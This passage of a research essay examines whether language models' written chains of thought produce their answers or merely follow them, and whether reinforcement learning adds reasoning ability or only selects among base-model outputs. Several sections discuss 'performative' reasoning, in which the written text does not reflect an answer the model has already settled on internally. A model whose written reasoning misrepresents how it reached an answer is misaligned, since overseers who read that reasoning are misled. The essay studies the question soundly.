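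The steering results don't establish that models decide first and think afterwards, although the paper's title suggests it. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning, so the steering could have worked through the reasoning as well as through an early decision. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with its reasoning switched on. On one benchmark, steering it towards using tools changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning had no effect on a choice already made, switching it off should have made little difference. One explanation is that each biased sentence became input for the next, so the effect of the steering grew.

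Decisions about tool use may also be unusually easy, since the prompt often makes it obvious that no available tool fits the request. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made three Qwen3 models give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. The models almost never changed their choice of tool, but they changed their answer on about half of the multiple-choice questions. Averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change.

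Those figures show how much text a developer might cut, but they are weaker evidence that the text served no purpose. Someone who adds up a bill correctly and then checks the total will also finish with the answer she had before checking, but the check could have changed her answer if the first total had been wrong.

### Recall questions and research-level questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison. It tests two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), on questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and often asks for facts. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to solve.

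At each point in the chain, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer using a probe, a forced answer, and a text reader. The text reader was another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that saw only the chain so far and identified which answer, if any, the text pointed to. Probes that used a single token's activations did little better than chance. The successful probes combined the activations from all the tokens so far and learned which ones to weigh most.

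Boppana and colleagues then compared how fast the predictions improved. They divided each chain into 20 equal parts, calculated how fast each method's accuracy rose in each part, and averaged the difference between the methods. An average near zero means that signs of the answer grew at about the same rate inside the model as in the written text.

| Model and questions | Gap between probe and text reader | Gap between forced answer and text reader |
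|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate when the reasoning began, and the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative reasoning and the second genuine reasoning. The contrast is sharp for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS the gap on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions is still about half as large as on MMLU.

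The probe's accuracy on MMLU hardly rose as the chain continued, which is better evidence than a gap alone that the reasoning is performative. A gap doesn't prove this, because a careful writer may also discuss every option before naming one. The nearly flat accuracy fits the computational account, since recalling a fact takes few sequential steps, which a large network can do in a single pass.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions show that the pattern can differ even within one test. One question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave the final answer more than 90% confidence from the start, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90% as the model discussed the options.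 At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

Kambhampati objected that the word "aha" in DeepSeek's "aha moment" doesn't indicate any change inside the model. Boppana and colleagues collected evidence that bears on this objection. They had a language model mark every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or suddenly realized something, then compared 215 MMLU responses in which the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout with 307 in which it didn't. The marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in the first group and 4.5% in the second.

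The researchers write that these moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large internal shifts, but this overstates a difference of about two to one. If responses in both groups were equally long, around three quarters of the moments would fall in the less confident group. This is still evidence that backtracking tends to accompany real uncertainty. The timing is less clear. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, reconsiderations were twice as common soon after a shift in the probe, but in GPT-OSS they seemed to come before the shift. The results also depended on how the researchers defined a shift. The written "wait" may therefore reflect a change that has already happened in some cases and help cause it in others.

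### A single sentence that settles the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point of commitment, after which further reasoning no longer changes the answer. They used forced answers in three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence *i*, the effect of that sentence is

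Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

The sentence with the largest increase in confidence marks the "commitment boundary". For example, if confidence after four successive sentences were 0.20, 0.22, 0.91 and 0.93, the boundary would be at the third sentence, which raises confidence by 0.69.

Real chains often look like this. In the smaller GPT-OSS model's solutions to mathematics problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the boundary, many chains went through one or more wrong answers that the model assigned some confidence to and then dropped. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to go through the same wrong answers, so these errors were not random.

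To check that the text before the boundary matters more, Scalena and colleagues changed some numbers by up to five in GPT-OSS's solutions to competition problems.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The written steps before the boundary clearly influenced the answer. The researchers call the text after it epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. That isn't quite right, because changing half of the later numbers in their own experiment altered 28% of the answers. The comparison is also uneven, because in the "before" condition the researchers removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that might have corrected the error.

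The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 usually reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. Difficulty seems to matter less here than in *Reasoning Theater*, which may be because Scalena and colleagues excluded every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. That would have removed most easy recall questions. The results for the remaining questions are evidence that when a chain helps, it often does so through a few decisive sentences, after which the model keeps writing.

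### When the first guess and the reasoning disagree

The analogy with human thinking predicts that a model will reason more when a quick answer conflicts with a worked-out one. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *The First Impression Problem*. For each question, they forced a reasoning model to answer immediately 64 times to get a distribution of first guesses. They then let it reason normally and measured how far the guesses were from its final answer.

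The first guesses were often poor. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 got 3% right by guessing and 77% right after reasoning, so the reasoning must have produced most of the correct answers. But the guesses still seemed to affect how long the model reasoned. The researchers split each set of questions in half by how close the guesses were to the reasoned answers.

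| Questions given to DeepSeek-R1 | Average tokens, guesses close to the final answer | Average tokens, guesses far from it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a word | 557 | 736 | +32% |
| Logic puzzles | 2,966 | 4,214 | +42% |
| AIME 2024 | 7,935 | 9,764 | +23% |

Two other models showed the same pattern, with differences of 21% to 43%. Harder questions could also explain this pattern, since they would require longer reasoning and make first guesses worse. But Dang and colleagues found that models took about equally long to first reach an answer in both groups. The extra tokens came afterwards, as the model reconsidered an answer it had already found.

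To test for a causal effect, they deleted the question from a smaller model's input as soon as its reasoning contained an answer. This shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The result is hard to interpret because a model that can't see the question can't check its answer against it, whether or not it has a first guess. Their other intervention is more convincing. Training false first guesses into the model made it reconsider more, and training in correct ones made it reconsider less.

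This result is one of the better pieces of evidence for the analogy, since people are also often slower when a tempting answer conflicts with a rule. But in De Neys's theory, conflict starts deliberation, while these models were already reasoning and the conflict only made them continue longer. The extra reasoning seldom improved the answer.

A model can also stick with its first guess after reasoning. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, told Qwen3-8B that a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive, because the car must be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts. Nine of its ten correct answers came with thinking mode on, but even in that mode it was wrong at least 85% of the time with every version of the prompt.

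Jo also used a second language model to answer questions about the first model's activations. In five of the six correct attempts examined, its answers indicated that the first model leaned towards "walk" shortly before recommending driving. This is consistent with a default answer that reasoning occasionally overrules, but six attempts are too few to establish that. The results also depend on how the question is worded. In a test where the text already contained the recommendation to walk, the second model identified it in 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked an open question and in 11 of 16 when the question named both options.

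In other tasks, reasoning regularly overturns an early response. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines how models read the word "some", which people often take to mean "some but not all" although its literal meaning allows "all". When forced to answer after 128 tokens, EXAONE-Deep gave the "not all" reading in 62% of cases. By the end of its reasoning, the share had fallen to 18%.

### What a readable answer may be

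In November 2026, two papers questioned whether a model has decided on an answer just because a probe can read that answer from its activations. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that a chain of thought usually mentions several candidates. Suppose the answer to a puzzle is Ruth, and the model is about to mention Omar to rule him out. The activations at that moment must contain whatever the model needs to write "Omar", so a probe that seems to read the model's choice might only be reading its next word.

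One test of whether the written reasoning produces the answer used Qwen3.5-4B on logic puzzles. Two probes, which are classifiers that read the model's internal activations, were trained at the same position, just before the chain of thought first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the next name and was right 97% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. The other predicted the final answer and was right 22% of the time, barely above the 19% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read from the activations only just before the model wrote it.

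Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, using MMLU questions, thinking mode and a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option letter, even before the chain had mentioned any letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the first test, and the researchers can't say which difference reversed the result.

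They also used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to try to reproduce Boppana and colleagues' finding that a probe can predict the final answer early in the reasoning. A quarter of the way through the reasoning on MMLU questions, their probe predicted the final answer 29% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing the most common letter. They rightly don't count this as a refutation, because their probe used only the last 64 tokens, one of their controls failed, and the model was far smaller. The original study also found that a 7-billion-parameter model's answers became much easier to predict only late in the chain.

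The other paper shows that an answer can be available to a model even when it isn't the one the model would give at that moment. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave sums to three versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of its training. All three could often give the right total before any reasoning. When Dalton interrupted the reasoning after the first few steps and asked for the total, accuracy fell sharply, and it recovered only near the end. By halfway through the reasoning, at most 19% of attempts had reached a correct answer that did not change afterward.

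The interruption itself may cause some of this drop. A model stopped just after writing "7 + 5 = 12, carry the 1" may give a partial result because it has been writing partial results. This is also a reason to distrust any single measure of whether a model has committed to an answer, since a probe can detect the information needed for the right total at a point where a forced answer would be wrong.

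Dalton's other experiments show that the written steps can matter more than the readable activations. Probes predicted the carries in a sum with moderate accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction did not change the answers the way a different carry would. When Dalton blocked the final version of the model from attending to the two written steps that computed and used a carry, its accuracy fell from 93% to 54%. Blocking two random steps lowered it only to 79%.

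In another test, Dalton took ten sums that two versions of the model answered correctly without reasoning, and gave both versions a chain of reasoning for each sum that ended in a wrong total. The earlier version repeated the wrong total all ten times, and the final version did so seven times. The written reasoning usually overrode the correct answer that the models could give without it.

A model can also reach an answer without writing out its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from single tokens of a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Some of these activations made it answer correctly. For each question, they then combined the successful and unsuccessful activations into a direction and turned the model's activations towards that direction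 once, before it answered. This raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. With a full chain, the model reached 69% and used about ten times as many tokens.

The result is less useful than it sounds, because Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answers to tell which activations were successful. The direction may therefore partly give the model the answer. The activations also came from a chain the model had already written, so they don't show that it had the answer beforehand. They do suggest that a chain can create useful internal states even if its words aren't the shortest way to use them. That may help explain how models can solve mazes after writing irrelevant traces.

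### The same component in different roles

Boppana and colleagues also compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 of different sizes on the same MMLU questions. In the full model, a probe could predict most answers almost immediately. In the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. The versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results to each other, between these two extremes. The chain can therefore be necessary for producing the answer in a small model, even if it mostly comes after the answer in a large one.

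Even large models need written steps on some tasks. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-32B worked on problems where each step depends on the last, such as going through a list of digits to find whether a count is odd or even, the probability of the final answer stayed flat until about one step before the end of the reasoning. On many tasks, probes found earlier hints of the answer, but these were rough and often wrong. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that nearly all the models it tested became more likely to give their final answer as they received more of their own reasoning.

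The written reasoning produces the answer when a question needs more steps than the model can take in one pass, and mostly follows the answer when it doesn't. Which questions need the extra steps varies by model. This makes it a problem to label the chain of thought System 2, because DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought can produce the answer to a physics problem but mostly follows the answer to a recall question. Its role can also change within a single response, since reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer no longer produces that answer.

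Defenders of the analogy could instead apply the System 2 label to individual episodes of reasoning. That would be closer to the psychology, since Evans and Stanovich classify processes, not parts of the brain, and people who answer a reflection problem correctly after thinking often gave the same answer at first. But then neither a model's design nor the length of its written reasoning would show whether the model had used System 2. Researchers would have to measure when the answer formed, and the label would add little to that measurement.

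Increasing a model's size affects it much as practice affects people. But people who know an answer by heart usually stop working it out on paper, while DeepSeek-R1 kept comparing the meanings of "New World Order" long after a probe could predict which one it would choose.

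## Does reasoning training do more than select among outputs the model could already give?

Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model produces. A reasoning model may therefore have learned only to give its best existing solutions more often. On that view, training has much the same effect as drawing many samples from the base model and keeping the best one. The rival view is that training teaches a model to make decisions, partway through a solution, that the base model would not make.

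Both views are compatible with the model deliberating when it answers. Expert Iteration trains its Hex network on moves selected by a search, and the network then picks moves without searching. By contrast, even if training only selected among solutions a reasoning model could already give, the model still writes each new solution step by step, and each step can depend on the one before. The dispute matters instead for the claim that training gives a model a System 2 it previously lacked.

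### What repeated sampling can find

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 6% | Almost 100% |
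| One in a billion | 0.0000001% | 0.000006% | 0.1% |

The claim that reasoning training only selects among outputs the base model could already give is informative when it specifies a feasible number of attempts. Language models give nearly every text some probability, however tiny, so the base model "could" almost always have written a given solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would contain the right solution if someone drew enough of them. A model that solves a problem one time in 20 has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but if its chance is one in a billion, even a million attempts will probably all fail.

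A high pass@k also doesn't give the user an answer, because someone still has to recognize the correct attempt. Majority voting can't always do this. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer. But in a vote among 100 attempts, the right answer wins only about 10% of the time, and among 1,000 attempts it wins less than once in 10,000 votes. More attempts make the vote less accurate because the two leading answers' shares of the vote get closer to 30% and 40%.

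### The case that training only selects

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar in programming and in questions about images, though most of those comparisons started from models that had already received some further training.

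Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems per attempt. On average, it solves 5% of them with one attempt each and 96% with 64. Training then raises its chance to 90% on five of the problems and lowers it to zero on the others. The trained model solves 45% with one attempt but only 50% with 64.

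*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. In its mathematical model, a language model draws on strategies that many problems share. Once the strategies specialize, any update that raises average success on the first attempt must lower success on some problem. If the loss reaches the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained one when both get many attempts per problem (large *k*). *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems the base model solves only occasionally, where training can destroy solutions that repeated attempts would have found.

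A correct final answer might be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the school-level problems it solved less than 5% of the time. The model produced at least one valid chain of thought on 24 of the 25 problems. They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones, although they checked this on only two problems.

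The most useful comparison in "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" is with distillation. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. This shows that pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, can detect an expansion of what a model can solve. It detected no expansion from the reinforcement learning studied in the paper.

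Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the 29 school-level problems that a base model of 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but that the trained version got right. When they drew 64 samples per problem from the base model, it solved all 29.

The base model could already solve most of these problems. A single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, and with 16 attempts per problem the model solved 91% of them. The formula would give 99% if every problem had the same 23.5% chance. The measured figure is lower because some problems were much harder than average, so the formula works for a single problem's success rate but not for an average over many problems.

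Du and colleagues also found that some of the apparent gain in reasoning came from better formatting. In another small model, most of the features they found that training had strengthened involved formatting, such as step breaks and the markers around an answer. When they amplified these features in the untrained model, its score under strict grading, which requires the right format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Its accuracy under lenient grading, which ignores format, changed much less.

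### Sharpening the base model's own preferences

If training only makes probable solutions more probable, changing how solutions are sampled from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this without any training in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the base model's probability for each complete solution to the power α = 4 and sampled from the resulting distribution, so a solution that was twice as probable as another became 2⁴ = 16 times as probable.

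Sharpening the probabilities of complete solutions differs from sharpening each token's probabilities separately. Suppose first step A leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, and first step B leads to two solutions with a probability of 0.3 each. Sharpening the first step alone favors B, because its total probability is 0.6 and A's is 0.4. But raising each complete solution's probability to the fourth power favors A, because 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 is more than 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162. The method favors first steps that lead to one high-probability solution, which resembles looking ahead.

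No program can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The program writes a draft *x*, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It replaces the draft with the new version *x′* with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]},

where *p* is the base model's probability for a text and *q*(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing *x′* when the draft is *x*. After enough rounds, the drafts follow the sharpened distribution. The table gives accuracy for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math.

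| Benchmark | Base model | Each token sharpened | Complete solutions sharpened | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, sharpening complete solutions recovered 87% of the gain from training, with no examples and no program to check answers. It used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Sharpening each token used no extra tokens and recovered two thirds of the gain. Much of this base model's weakness therefore came from how often it sampled tokens to which it assigned low probability.

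Karan and Du report an even larger success with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, which solved 73% of the programming problems with sharpened sampling and 13% after training. But that training was on mathematics and had lowered the model's programming score from 21% to 13%, so the comparison mostly shows that the training went badly.

### Borrowing a few tokens

The most direct evidence against the selection view comes from harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised its accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then changed how the base model generated text and measured how much of the gain each change recovered:

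recovery = (accuracy with the change − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00).

| What generated the text | Accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, sharpened sampling at selected points | 9.84% | None |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, using its own top token wherever it disagrees with the trained model | 14.74% | 51% |
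| Base model, using the trained model's top token wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

Sharpened sampling in its original form did no better. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most probable token scored 13.3%. It gave no improvement on the 2024 problems. It also made the model more likely to repeat itself or run out of space before answering.

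On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, sharpening did recover 18% to 27% of the gain in three models. That is still far below Karan and Du's 87%, partly because the two teams started from different baselines. Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens each token's probabilities, and Karan and Du's figure includes the benefit of that sharpening. The results on AIME are probably worse because the method favors solutions to which the base model assigns high probability, and on hard problems those solutions are often wrong.

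Some kinds of selection do help on these problems. When the yearly results from Zhang and colleagues are added up, a majority vote among 16 of the base model's answers was right on 20 of the 120 problems, or 16.7%. That is about 70% of the way from the base model's single-attempt score to the trained model's. A perfect checker would do better still. In a larger run, the base model solved 20.8% of the problems within four attempts, and the trained model solved 19.8% with one. So the base model often had the right answer among its first few, but its own probabilities didn't identify it. Training removed much of the need for a vote or a checker, though voting also raised the trained model's score, to 25.8%.

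In the experiment with borrowed tokens, both models received the same text before every token. The program sampled the next token from the base model unless the two models disagreed on the most probable one, which happened at about 4% of positions. In those cases, it used the trained model's choice. On MATH-500, this method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain from training in three pairs of models.

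The base model's 96% share of the tokens doesn't measure its contribution, because the trained model had to read everything to make its few choices, and each borrowed token changed what the base model wrote next. With the borrowed tokens, the average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the trained model's own. Part of the benefit may therefore come from serial depth, because longer solutions allow more steps.

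It is surprising that one word recovers a third of the gain. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often started calculating immediately. The word may lead the base model to continue in the style of someone working carefully through a problem, which would make this another case of imitation. The 35% figure is uncertain, because making the model start with "Alright, I" recovered only 17%, and the base model's accuracy varied by about two points between runs.

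The later tokens added another 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6) and are harder to explain as a change of style. Three quarters of them were ordinary changes of wording, but a few turned a conclusion into a check. In one solution, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809 and was about to move on when the trained model supplied "Wait". The base model then wrote that it had to check for double counting.

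Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule, such as whenever the base model wrote a heading after a formula. Accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model used the word about six times per solution, but when the researchers inserted it six or more times into the base model's solutions under another rule, every solution was wrong. Kambhampati's group argues that words like "wait" and "aha" are imitations of human writing. This experiment suggests that the word can help when it comes at the right point, and that training taught the model something about where to put it.

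Training therefore seems to select among next steps more than among finished solutions. Whether a step is good depends on what the model has written so far, so selecting steps is compatible with deliberation and may be part of it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that the trained model can solve problems the base model can't. With 256 attempts, the two solved almost the same share of the AIME problems, 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but narrowly not over the base model alone.

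### Training for longer

Reinforcement learning has difficulty with problems that a model never solves, because there is no successful solution to reinforce. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in their training runs. At that rate, a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem on each attempt would need to see it about 125 million times, on average, to solve it once.

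*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this to explain why standard training stays within what the base model can already do. It argues that training needs some outside structure, such as a curriculum that arranges the training problems in a helpful order, before rewards become informative on such problems.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could work. Suppose a solution requires 30 decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of getting all 30 right is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. Now suppose training on shorter problems, which the model sometimes solves, raises its success rate on each decision to 90%. Its chance of solving the long problem becomes 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and 64 attempts will probably include a correct one.

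The base model could already make every decision in that solution, but nobody could have found the whole solution by sampling. One side can say that training made the right choices more likely, and the other that it made the problem solvable. The second description is more useful to anyone who wants the problem solved.

There is some evidence that longer training does more than select among outputs the model could already give. Du and colleagues trained their small model for 2,000 more steps after it seemed to have stopped improving. Its accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the additional gain wasn't just formatting. They didn't test whether the base model could have solved the same problems with many attempts. They also cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and others, which reports that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model solves. Yue and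 colleagues leave open whether more training would let a trained model overtake its base model at large *k*. A ceiling found in the training runs available to them need not apply to longer ones.

### Search in a model that writes nothing

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that seems to compare alternatives without writing any of them as output. Huginn passes its internal values through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so researchers can stop it after any repetition and read off the answer it would give.

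Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions and read its probabilities for the four options after each of 30 repetitions. At first the probabilities were roughly equal. Then one option began to lead, and the model either settled on it or switched to another. One question stated that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are classified as. The model first favored "fish" and then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

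Such reversals occurred in 32% of cases. In 72% of them, the option the model abandoned was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The model also took longer when the question was harder. Its probabilities kept changing for 54% more repetitions with plausible wrong options than with absurd ones, and they never settled when none of the options was correct.

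This looks a lot like De Neys's account of human reasoning, in which a tempting answer loses to a better one. It is also deliberation in the sense used here, since each repetition starts from the result of the last and can change the answer. A defender of the analogy could fairly say that the model does this without copying how people write about their thoughts.

But "search" may be too strong a word for this. A tree search develops one candidate and then goes back to try another, whereas Cui and Ye observed probability moving among four options supplied by the question. A network that gradually settles on the best-supported option, like the one that explained the behavior of most of Forst and Glöckner's participants, could produce the same probability curves. The reversals did help, since the answer the model switched away from was always wrong and the new one was correct 52% of the time.

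### What small models can show about the new proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, writes that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", unlike the codes specialists had been using (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). More proofs followed in November, including one of the Riemann hypothesis (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

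These proofs show that a system containing a language model isn't limited to solutions in its training text, but they don't refute the selection view. Yue and colleagues claim that a trained model is limited to solutions its *base model* would produce in a reasonable number of attempts. Even a construction that surprises every specialist might be one that the base model proposes once in a thousand tries, and nobody outside OpenAI can sample that base model to check.

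The cost of these proofs narrows the possible explanations. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. At that price, a million attempts at one problem would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and they would still almost certainly fail if the base model's chance were one in a billion. So if selection explains these proofs, the base model must already have had a fair chance of finding them. In that case, selection would be much more powerful than the phrase "only selects" suggests.

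The release also doesn't show how much the model searched while working. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that OpenAI used 10,000 agents for its earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. But a single agent with millions of tokens can still write many drafts and discard most of them. The raw reasoning would show whether it did, but OpenAI published only ten summaries. Leech and colleagues note that about 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can check. For those problems, an exact selector was at least possible.

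The results from the small models can't establish how the large one works, because the small models' training was shorter and used problems with known answers that a program could check. But the results show that a few well-placed decisions can improve accuracy, and the experiments provide a method for finding those decisions. OpenAI could apply this method to the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by giving its base model the argument up to the point where the new code appears and counting how often the model proposes that code.

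## Experiments that would separate deliberation from search over outputs

The contrast between deliberation and search may be false, because people search too. From the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the theory that people solve problems by heuristic search, trying possible steps towards a solution and using clues to decide which ones to pursue. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, calls this theory the centerpiece of our understanding of how people solve unfamiliar problems, but considers it seriously incomplete. If human deliberation is a kind of search, evidence that a language model searches can't show that it doesn't deliberate.

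One of Newell and Simon's examples of search is solving the equation ax + b = cx + d. The solver subtracts cx from both sides because there is an unwanted x on the right, then subtracts b, then divides. Each step modifies the previous expression, and whatever is still wrong with the result determines the next step. Sampling 100 complete answers and keeping the best is a different kind of search, because nothing in one answer affects the next.

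A better question is therefore whether a search selects among finished answers or among intermediate results that later steps use. A search that selects among intermediate results is deliberation in the sense used here, whether a person, a model or a program around the model does it.

Text that looks like a search doesn't show where the selection happens. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) prompted 15 open models to imitate a tree search within a single reply. In its bat-and-ball example, one branch rejects 10 cents, two others arrive at 5 cents, and a vote picks 5 cents. These prompts helped on open-ended number puzzles but failed on smaller models. The study didn't keep the replies the same length, so the extra tokens may account for some of the benefit. A model could also settle on 5 cents before writing out the three branches.

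### Twenty steps, with the check in two different places

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right with probability 0.7. The chance that a whole chain is right is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. A program that samples complete chains and checks only the final answer will need about 1,250 chains on average, or 25,000 steps. A program that checks every step, and has the same model retry until the step is right, needs an average of 1/0.7 attempts per step, or about 29 in all. Both figures assume that the checks are perfect.

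Real checks make mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for what follows. If a candidate is right with probability *p*, and the check accepts a share *t* of right candidates and a share *f* of wrong ones, then the share of accepted candidates that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

For a single problem, a program that picks at random among the accepted candidates can't do better than this, however many samples it draws. If a check accepts 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and we apply it to single steps, each accepted step is right 95.5% of the time. All 20 steps are then right about 39% of the time, after about 30 attempts. If we apply the same check to finished chains, an accepted answer is right only 0.7% of the time, because wrong chains outnumber right ones by more than a thousand to one.

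That comparison somewhat understates the value of checking finished answers, which can be much more reliable than checking individual steps. Anybody can add up the prices of the bat and the ball, but it may be hard to tell whether step 7 of a proof brings it closer to the conclusion. The step-by-step method also needs a check that lets through only about 1% of wrong steps to get the whole chain right 90% of the time.

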